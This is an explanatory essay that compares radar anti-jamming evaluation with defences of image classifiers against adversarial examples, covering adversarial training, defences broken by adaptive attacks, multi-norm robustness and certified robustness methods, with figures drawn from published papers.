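The channel game counts pulses that get through, but engineers often measure a protection by the extra jamming it forces an opponent to produce. S. L. Johnston introduced the ECCM improvement factor for this purpose in a 1974 article. *A Global Approach to Objective Evaluation and Comparison of Potential Performances* (ElAyadi and Ibrahim, 1999) defines it as the jamming signal needed to cause a given effect with the protection, divided by the signal needed without it, in decibels. If a jammer needs 1 watt to break a radar's track without the protection and 100 watts with it, the factor is 20 decibels.

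The factor depends on both the protection and the jammer. Würzlaus, the German fix for chaff, had a factor of about 9.5 decibels (ninefold) against chaff, but that figure did not measure how well the radar would work against noise. The approximate factors below show how much the value can vary for one radar.

| Protection | Spot jammer in the sidelobes | Noise jammer on the target that follows hops | Pull-off repeater on the target |
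|---|---|---|---|
| Random hopping over 20 channels | 13 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Sidelobe canceller | 20 to 30 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| Leading-edge tracking | 0 dB or less | 0 dB or less | High, unless the jammer predicts the pulse |
| Ten times the transmitter power | 10 dB | 10 dB | 10 dB, if the repeater is already at full output |

A factor can even be negative. Leading-edge tracking can have one of −13 decibels against noise that covers its whole receiver band. A designer who expected only the spot jammer would choose the canceller. A designer who could add only one protection and had no idea which jammer would appear might choose more power, because its worst result is better than the worst result of any other option.

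ElAyadi and Ibrahim point out that Johnston's factor can rate a device or a chain of devices, but not a whole radar. Transmitter power and antenna gain affect resistance to jamming, although engineers don't usually count them as ECCM. Many modern protections are also part of the basic design, so engineers can't easily switch them off to measure their effect.

Their alternative method scores frequency agility separately against barrage noise, a jammer that measures each frequency and retunes, and a jammer that learns the hopping code. If the radar uses 20 frequencies, the score against barrage noise is 20. Suppose the retuning jammer needs a fifth of the time the radar spends on each frequency. Until it has retuned, it has to spread its power over all 20, so the score is 20 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.8. If the code repeats every six minutes during a one-hour mission, the same reasoning gives 20 ×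 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.9 against the jammer that learns it.

The method then averages the three values, assuming the three types of jammer are equally likely, which gives 9.2 before a separate adjustment for easier detection. That average is more than three times the protection the radar would have against the jammer that learns the code. Averaging this way could also rank two radars in the wrong order if one type of jammer were much more common than the others.

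### Choosing layers

USAFA ECE's lesson presents every protection as a counter to a specific attack. For example, frequency agility counters spot jamming, and irregular pulse intervals counter noise cover pulses. No protection is enough by itself, but each one adds complexity, weight and cost, so designers have to choose which to include based on the threats they expect.

The lesson itself allows for some generic hardening, though this, taken literally, would rule it out. It credits very low sidelobes with countering all jamming and interception through the sidelobes. Whatever the waveform, an opponent has to use more power, come closer or get into the main beam. Very low sidelobes don't help against a jammer already in the main beam, so they are generic only within a class of attacks, but that class is far larger than spot jamming.

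Other protections cover less than the lesson suggests. For example, it recommends pulse compression against a jammer that replays the radar's pulse but cannot reproduce its code. A DRFM copies the code along with the pulse, so pulse compression doesn't protect against it.

More transmitter power is perhaps the best candidate for a generic feature, since it helps against all three jammers in the table, but it also makes the radar easier to find. A radar's detection range grows with the fourth root of its power, while the range at which an aircraft's warning receiver can detect the radar grows with the square root, so sixteen times the power doubles the first range and quadruples the second. ElAyadi and Ibrahim therefore derive an upper limit on power for a radar that needs to detect an aircraft before the aircraft detects it.

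They also find that the long pulses used in pulse compression, which help a radar against noise, can make deception easier. If a radar keeps the same average power and pulse rate but makes its pulses ten times longer, its peak power falls to a tenth. A repeater limited by its own peak output then needs only a tenth as much power to match the echo.

No feature works against every opponent, but some are much harder to get around than others. An opponent may defeat a hopping code with new software, whereas very low sidelobes may force a jamming aircraft to fly closer to the defender's weapons. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* counts the extra work agility makes for a jammer as a benefit in itself.

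Layering protections makes sense because they fail against different jammers. Against the spot jammer in the table, random hopping and a canceller could together provide at least 33 decibels of protection if neither interfered with the other. Against the two jammers on the target, they would provide none, and adding another sidelobe defence would not help. A designer worried about the worst case should spend the next part of the budget on the jammers against which the combined protection is weakest.

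Designers could add leading-edge tracking against a pull-off repeater, or a home-on-jam missile against a noise jammer on the target. Neither has to replace the broader protections, so the radar still has its low sidelobes and transmitter power if the designers guess wrong about the jammer.

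## Is adversarial training a patch or a broad defence?

Adversarial training can be a patch or a broad defence, depending on how thoroughly training searches for inputs that fool the model. If the search keeps producing the same kind of altered input, the model may learn to handle only that kind. A search that comes close to finding the worst change the threat model allows can also help the model resist attacks its developers never tried.

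### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training adjusts a model's internal values, called weights, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is a number that grows when the model favours a wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

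Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all examples. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. An exact solution would be a minimax strategy against every attacker who stays within S, however they find δ.

The toy classifier, which returns "ship" when 2a − b + 2c exceeds 1.42, can illustrate one training step. The worst change within an L∞ limit of 0.02 turns its picture of a ship into (0.48, 0.32, 0.38), which scores only 1.40. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise this score. For example, adding a tenth of the altered input to the weights (2, −1, 2) gives (2.048, −0.968, 2.038). The altered input now scores about 1.45, and no other change within the limit gives the ship picture a lower score. The update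 may also raise the scores of pictures without ships, so the procedure has to repeat the step on many examples of both kinds.

The worst change is easy to calculate for the toy classifier because it is linear. In a neural network, the most harmful direction can shift as the picture changes, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it in several small steps, using projected gradient descent (PGD). They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each brightness value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is an L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

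The search starts at a random point within the limit. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and the search moves the value by 2 in that direction. It then pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it. After seven steps, the procedure updates the weights using the altered pictures. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so one update takes about eight pairs of passes instead of one.

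PGD finds a harmful change but doesn't prove that no worse one exists, so adversarial training minimises an underestimate of the worst loss. To judge how large the error might be, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses for each picture were similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD, but acknowledged that a rare, much worse change could still exist.

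The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8 per cent after a 20-step PGD attack. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered pictures. A comparable network with ordinary training labels no pictures correctly under attack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The adversarially trained network also labelled 46.8 per cent correctly under an attack with a different loss function, which was not used in training, so its protection was not specific to the seven-step attack.

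### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a cheaper attack that takes only one step:

x + ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once and moves every value by the full limit ε in the direction that increases the loss. This gives the worst change for the toy classifier, and nearly the worst for any network whose loss is close to linear within the limit. Training with this method takes about two passes per update instead of eight.

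However, the training can make the loss less linear. FGSM moves almost every value by exactly 8, so the training examples come only from the corners of the permitted set. The model can learn to label those corners correctly while a change that moves some values by 3 or 4 still fools it. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) explains that FGSM stops working when the loss suddenly becomes much less linear. FGSM then no longer finds the harmful changes that the model needs to learn to resist.

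*Fast is better than free* (2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to this failure, in which the model's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes one case on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Around the 13th pass through the training images, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapses while accuracy under FGSM jumps. A developer who tested only with FGSM would wrongly think the model had become more robust.

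Developers can check accuracy under PGD during training and stop before the collapse. They can also start FGSM from a random point, as *Fast is better than free* did. Its model scored 43.21 per cent on RobustBench in late 2020, close to the 44.04 per cent scored by Mądry and colleagues' larger network. One-step training can therefore protect against far more than the one-step attack.

The random start stops working at larger limits. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed a version with stronger noise, which trained three times as fast as an earlier remedy and avoided the collapse in their tests. But *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that this version also failed at 32/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Its accuracy was 10.3 per cent at 16/255, close to the 10.9 per cent of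 ten-step training, but fell to zero at 32/255, where ten-step training kept 4.1 per cent. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that some remedies can take as long as multi-step training, which removes the reason for using one step.

### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

Many other defences seemed to stop PGD because they hid the gradient that it follows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. All nine were said to work even if the attacker knew the model and the defence, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on missing, random or useless gradients, although harmful changes still existed within the limit. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

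One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the encoding itself to calculate the model's output, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Accuracy fell to zero from the 50 per cent that the encoding's developers had reported.

The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training against their own attack, and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent, while Mądry and colleagues' model, which used adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47 per cent. Adding the encoding had made the model weaker because the developers had trained it against an attack that missed many harmful changes.

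Another defence randomly resized each picture and padded its edges. Its developers thought that attacking many random variants at once was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the variants and found changes that worked across them, which reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. Randomness gave no protection because one small change to a picture worked on all the variants, whereas a jammer with limited power can cover only some of a hopping radar's channels.

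Developers increasingly tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 published defences, nearly all of which had already undergone such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used known tools. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence works.

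*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) calls adaptive attacks "counter-counter measures". In radar, the similar term "electronic counter-countermeasures" refers to the defender's techniques, not the attacker's.

Adversarial training with PGD has lasted much better than the defences that hid gradients. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8 per cent accuracy under attack in 2017, and RobustBench still listed their method at 44.04 per cent in late 2020. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks developed after the original paper. Four other published defences on the same list scored below 2 per cent. A patch against one attack would probably not have held up so well against later ones.

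### Current accuracy and cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust model in each of four tests. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

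| Pictures | Limit on the change | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column partly reflects better architectures, so it overstates the loss from adversarial training. Where Bunzel could compare robust models with ordinary versions of the same architecture, the average loss in clean accuracy under the L∞ limits was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

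Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a developer must choose between the best robust model for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ limit and the best ordinary one. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked picture and all errors are equally serious, the robust model labels more pictures correctly only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of them. If attacks are rarer but a single successful one would do great harm, the robust model may still be the better choice.

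RobustBench's leaderboard doesn't list how much compute training takes, but the amount is clearly large. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a later copy of the table, in which the two leading entries from 2023 each used 50 million extra synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. The multi-step search multiplies the computation, since ten-step training needs about 11 passes per update instead of one.

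All four leading models in the table also use an add-on from *MeanSparse* (2024). Applied after training, it removes small variations in the network's internal signals. When its developers ran an adaptive test on a smaller network, the add-on raised robust accuracy from 51.56 per cent to between 53.56 and 55.26 per cent, depending on the setting. Given what Tramèr and colleagues found, outside researchers should attack the large models too. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites such tests to keep developers from fitting their defences too closely to AutoAttack. The best model from 2023 reached 71.07 per cent without the add-on, so most of the improvement since 2017 doesn't depend on it.

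Progress appears to have slowed, although this may partly reflect which models researchers submit. In July 2026, Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares recent methods on a medium-sized network. The methods it lists from 2025 and 2026 are only 48 to 50 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 under its strongest test. Even the best model on RobustBench misclassifies about one picture in four when the attacker stays within the limit used in training.

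### Changes of another kind

An attacker can also make a change outside the set S. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested how well protection against one norm carries over to another. Besides L∞, they used the L1 norm, which sums the sizes of all the changes. Their limits on CIFAR-10 were 4/255 for L∞ and about 7.8 for L1. The last column below gives the accuracy when the attacker can choose the more harmful kind of change for each picture.

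| Training | Unaltered pictures | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training against L1 attacks carried over fairly well to L∞ attacks, but training against L∞ did not carry over well to L1. Transfer was even worse between L∞ attacks and rotations with small shifts. The model trained against L∞ attacks was only 8.7 per cent accurate when the attacker could choose between an L∞ change and a rotation with a shift. A model trained only on rotations and shifts had 0 per cent accuracy under an L∞ attack.

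On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained against L∞ attacks learned a narrow defence. Most of the pixels are pure black or white, so its first layer could use thresholds to ignore brightness changes smaller than the training limit of 0.3. The model kept 91.1 per cent accuracy under L∞ attacks, but only 12.1 per cent under L1 and 11.3 per cent under L2. Under L2, PGD alone had left accuracy at 78.1 per cent because the thresholds hid the gradient, and attacks that don't use gradients exposed the weakness. PGD can therefore be misleading for one norm even when it is reliable for another.

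Tramèr and Boneh also proved that for some data, no classifier can resist both kinds of change well. In one example, each input has the label +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals the label. There are also 10,000 weak features, which vary randomly but average 0.03 times the label, so together they reveal it too. Changing every weak feature by 0.06 can reverse their averages to −0.03 times the label. This change measures only 0.06 in the L∞ norm but 600 in L1, while reversing the strong feature takes a change of 2 in either norm. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.06 can therefore reverse only the weak features, while one with an L1 limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but few of the weak ones.

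Suppose the strong feature of an input suggests +1 and the weak features suggest −1. The input could be a +1 after the L∞ attack or a −1 after the L1 attack. Both cases give the classifier the same input, so its accuracies against the two attacks can't add up to more than 100 per cent. The trade-off is less severe on real pictures, where the CIFAR-10 model with both kinds of training reached 65.7 and 62.5 per cent, a total of about 128.

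*Auto-ART* (2026) argues that robustness scores for a single norm still hide worst-case failures. It tests ten L∞ models from RobustBench, including one with 70.69 per cent robust accuracy, against L2 and L1 attacks as well as L∞ ones. The norms permit sets of changes that only partly overlap. For example, an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.5 who changes only one colour value can move it by about 128 out of 255, which is 16 times what an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows.

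### Training against several kinds of change

Developers can respond by training against every kind of change they can list. Tramèr and Boneh ran both L∞ and L1 attacks on each training picture and used whichever caused the greater loss. Against an attacker who can choose either attack, this raised accuracy from 16.4 per cent, the figure for L∞ training alone, to 61.1 per cent. It lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points under L∞ attacks and by less than one point on unaltered pictures, which is a good trade if L1 attacks are at all likely.

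The main drawback is computing time. Tramèr and Boneh used 10 steps for the L∞ attack and 20 for the L1 attack, so each update took about 31 passes, compared with 11 for the L∞ attack alone. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) reduces this time by covering the different kinds of change during training instead of using them all at once. If each update used one of the two attacks at random, the average would be about 16 passes. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) weights the kinds of change differently during training, based on how smooth the loss is for each, and claims the best results at the time.

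Listing each kind of change separately doesn't cover all the combinations, because an attacker can mix several kinds in one picture. Tramèr and Boneh's model, trained against L∞ changes and rotations, kept 65.7 per cent accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind for each picture. Its accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller L∞ change.

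Raising the limit for a single kind of perturbation also reduces robust accuracy. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, ten-step training on CIFAR-10 gave 46.95 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255, 22.29 at 16/255 and 11.48 at 32/255, which is close to the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. A developer can't make adversarial training generic just by choosing a very large S, because the model may no longer be accurate enough to use.

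### Patch or hardening

Adversarial training resembles a patch when the attack used in training is too weak to find most of the harmful changes to an input. Examples are one-step training after catastrophic overfitting and thermometer encoding trained against its developers' own attack. The resulting model resists one way of searching for harmful changes, so an attacker can defeat it by searching more carefully within the same limit on their size.

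Multi-step training is closer to generic hardening. Like a sidelobe canceller, it can work against attacks its designers have never seen, as long as they belong to the right class. For multi-step training, that class is changes within S. Training against several kinds of change widens the class, as adding another layer of protection does for a radar.

Multi-step training is also slower to apply than a patch. A developer who learns of a new kind of change has to generate new examples and retrain the model, which takes several times the computation of ordinary training. Developers therefore need to choose most of the protection in advance, as they would with generic hardening. But the search may have missed a harmful change within S, and ruling that out for a particular picture requires a proof, as in certified robustness.

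## How broad is the protection that certified robustness gives?

Certified robustness rules out every successful attack within the certified radius, but the radius is usually small and applies to only one way of measuring a change. Each certificate also covers only one input, so a developer has to calculate a separate radius for every picture. Researchers summarise a whole model by its certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

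The ideal radius would be the exact distance to the nearest picture with a different label. But even checking whether such a picture exists within a given distance is NP-complete for common types of network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), so no known method can do it quickly for every large network. Practical methods therefore calculate a distance that is safe but may be shorter than necessary. The main ones are randomised smoothing, interval bound propagation and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

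### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker can change the picture without changing that label.

The noise is Gaussian. The program adds an independent random number to each brightness value, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then classifies 100,000 new ones and counts how often that label appears. From the count, it calculates a lower bound, p_A, on the label's true probability. The bound has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high. All the other labels together have a probability of at most 1 − p_A, so the program uses that as an upper bound, p_B,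 for the runner-up. The certified radius in the L2 norm is

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the label "ship". Then p_A is 0.99, p_B is 0.01, and the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or 1.16. If p_A were 0.6, the radius would be 0.13. If p_A doesn't exceed 0.5, the program abstains.

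Increasing the noise level σ gives a larger radius for the same vote, but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for one classifier on CIFAR-10 at several noise levels. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 57.0 to 32.2 per cent, but increased it at a radius of 1 from zero to 19.3 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.6 to 48.0 per cent.

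The drop to zero comes from the limited number of votes. Even if all 10,000 copies in these tests received the same label, the statistical bound would limit the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ is 0.25. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to about 3.8σ.

Sun and colleagues' own method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, so an attack within it can change neither the noise level nor the label. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 45.3 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 17.8 per cent at 1.25. The fixed σ of 0.25 gives higher certified accuracy at 0.5, so the main benefit of adapting the noise is that one model can certify both small and large radii.

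### Why attacks within the radius fail

A change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote can't change much.

Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case. Among all classifiers that return "ship" for 99 per cent of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary between "ship" and everything else. The boundary lies at right angles to the attacker's change, 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture. After a change with an L2 norm of r, the share of votes for "ship" is

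Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. A change of 1 moves the cloud two standard deviations towards the boundary when σ is 0.5, so "ship" still receives about 63 per cent of the votes. Its share falls to 50 per cent only when the change reaches 1.16. No classifier can lose more votes than this worst case, so "ship" keeps its majority after any smaller change.

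The calculation uses only the size of the change, not how the attacker found it or how the network is designed. No formula based on the vote alone could guarantee protection against larger changes, because some classifiers with the same vote fail just beyond 1.16.

The proof has two practical gaps. First, if each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, a set of 10,000 could contain up to ten invalid ones on average. Second, the program uses fewer copies for everyday predictions than for certification. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a change just inside the radius that leaves the vote almost evenly split, which forces the program to abstain much of the time. The attacker can stop the program from returning a label but cannot make it return a wrong one, much as a noise jammer hides an echo without creating a false one.

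### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses ranges instead of random noise. It starts with the range of values an attacker could give each input, then calculates, layer by layer, the range every value inside the network could take. If the lowest possible score for one label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, no change within the input ranges can alter the predicted label.

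The toy classifier calculates 2a − b + 2c. With an L∞ limit of 0.02, the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) can change so that a is between 0.48 and 0.52, b is between 0.28 and 0.32, and c is between 0.38 and 0.42. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.48 − 0.32 + 2 × 0.38 = 1.40, and the highest is 1.60. With a threshold of 1.39, the classifier would return "ship" for every permitted change.

These ranges are exact for a single layer but can become too wide in later ones, because IBP doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose one layer calculates a + b and a − b, and the next adds the two results to get 2a. If a and b can each vary by 0.02 in either direction, 2a can vary by 0.04. But IBP allows 0.04 for each result, and therefore 0.08 for their sum. If ten layers each added another factor of two, the final range would be about 1,000 times too wide.

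Developers therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which strengthens the proof but reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an IBP network for CIFAR-10 with only 48.9 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures and 35.3 per cent certified accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Attacks at that limit reduced its accuracy to 35.4 per cent, so a stronger proof could raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

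### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz-bounded network has a limit, the Lipschitz constant L, on how fast its output can change as its input changes. For the toy classifier, L is the L2 length of its weights, √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3, so an L2 change of size r can move the score by at most 3r. The score of 1.50 is 0.095 above the threshold of 1.405, so any L2 change smaller than 0.095/3, or about 0.032, leaves the label the same. This is why the toy classifier withstood every L2 change of 0.03.

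A network with several labels produces a score for each. Its certified L2 radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The factor √2 allows for changes that lower one score while raising the other.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives an upper bound on L, the constant for the whole network. If each of ten layers can double a change in its input, the bound is 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers usually build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, often with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without changing its length. They then train the network to produce large margins.

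A large margin alone doesn't make a network robust. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network that has a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 picture, but the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

The proof also depends on the software calculating L correctly. One common method approaches a layer's true constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally verified one certification program found exploitable flaws in an earlier one. In one demonstration, the earlier program certified 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although attacks produced many adversarial examples within that distance.

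### Cost and certified accuracy

Lipschitz-bounded networks take the least computation to use because a single pass produces both the label and the radius. Smoothing takes thousands of passes. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. Sun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 still took 14 seconds per picture with a fixed noise level and 23 seconds with an adaptive one, on a newer processor but with larger models.

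Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that smoothing is easy to divide among many processors and needs only enough memory to hold the model. IBP often needs just one pass, but calculating and storing all the ranges takes enough time and memory to limit the size of the network.

Smoothing also works with almost any classifier, whereas the other two methods restrict the classifier's design. For example, standard attention layers, which are central to modern language models and many image models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) with a certificate of this kind at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

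*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled an attention-free, Lipschitz-bounded network to two billion parameters. The table compares its results with those of Sun and colleagues' adaptive smoothing and the interval-trained networks listed in the 2025 paper.

| Method | Pictures | Norm and radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
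| Lipschitz-bounded | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 70.5% | 45.3% |
| Interval-trained | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| Interval-trained | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz-bounded | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Adaptive smoothing | ImageNet | L2, 1 | 74.0% | 48.0% |

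On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz-bounded network does better at small radii. It certified 68.6 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.28, while adaptive smoothing certified 57.5 per cent at 0.25. On ImageNet, smoothing certified more than twice as many pictures as the network did at a radius of 1, but it had the advantage of two large pretrained models, one to remove the noise and one to classify the picture.

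Hu and colleagues seem too strict in arguing that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. The operator can lower that chance by using more noisy copies, and the classifier's ordinary errors are far more common. The time smoothing needs for certification is a more serious problem. Larger Lipschitz-bounded networks could close the accuracy gap, but enlarging Hu and colleagues' network from one billion to two billion values raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.3 percentage points at a radius of 1.

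### The same certificate in another norm

An L2 certificate also covers some L∞ changes, but usually very small ones. Changing each of d values by c produces an L2 change of c√d. An L2 radius of R therefore covers every L∞ change up to

R / √d.

Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount gives an L2 change of √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. The radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example therefore covers changes of up to 0.021, or about 5/255, to every value. Developers commonly use a limit of 8/255 in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which would take an L2 radius of 1.74 to cover. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' adaptive method had a certified accuracy of 8.8 per cent, about a quarter of that of the interval-trained network, which targeted the L∞ norm directly.

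The problem grows with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers a change of only about 0.8/255 to each, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale. Cohen and colleagues note that larger pictures remain recognisable with more noise, so a developer can partly compensate by raising σ.

A network may resist more than its certificate covers. The 2025 paper on block reflector layers tested a Lipschitz-bounded network whose certified accuracy was 42.5 per cent at an L2 radius of 0.42, which converts to L∞ changes of about 1.9/255. Under an L∞ attack with a limit of 2/255, the network kept 68.8 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the interval-trained networks. At 8/255, it kept only 21.0 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for networks trained for that limit. Protection therefore carried over to small L∞ changes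 much better than to large ones, though no proof guarantees the accuracies measured under attack.

Conversion works better for the L1 norm. The L2 norm of a change is never larger than its L1 norm, so an L2 radius of 1.16 covers every change with an L1 norm of up to 1.16.

Changes that rearrange a picture or cover part of it easily exceed all these limits. Suppose a slight rotation changes each value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 0.05. The L2 norm of the change is then about 2.8. A sticker covering five by five pixels affects 75 values, and changing each by 0.5 produces an L2 norm of 4.3. Both norms exceed a radius of 1.16, and both changes also fall outside an L∞ certificate at 8/255, because 0.05 and 0.5 are larger than 0.031.

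### Certificates for patches and text edits

Developers can also write certificates for one form of attack, such as an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that an attacker sticks on an object. The patch can contain any colours but covers only a limited area.

One such defence classifies many narrow strips of a picture separately and chooses the label with the most votes. Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide and the program uses 32 vertical strips, each four pixels wide and starting one pixel after the previous one, wrapping around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. If 26 strips are classified as "ship" and six as "truck", the worst patch changes eight "ship" votes to "truck". "Ship" still wins by 18 to 14, so the label stays the same whatever the patch looks like.

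The guarantee depends on the number and width of the patches. Two separate patches of the same width could touch 16 strips and reverse the result to 10 votes against 22. A faint change across the whole picture affects every strip, so the vote count provides no protection against it, even if the change is well within what an ordinary L2 certificate covers. Each strip also shows only a small part of the object, which usually reduces accuracy.

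Certificates for text work in a similar way. Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz-based method for language classifiers that measures distance by the number of edits to the text. The certificate covers any edits up to a set limit, but a longer rewrite can exceed that limit without changing the meaning.

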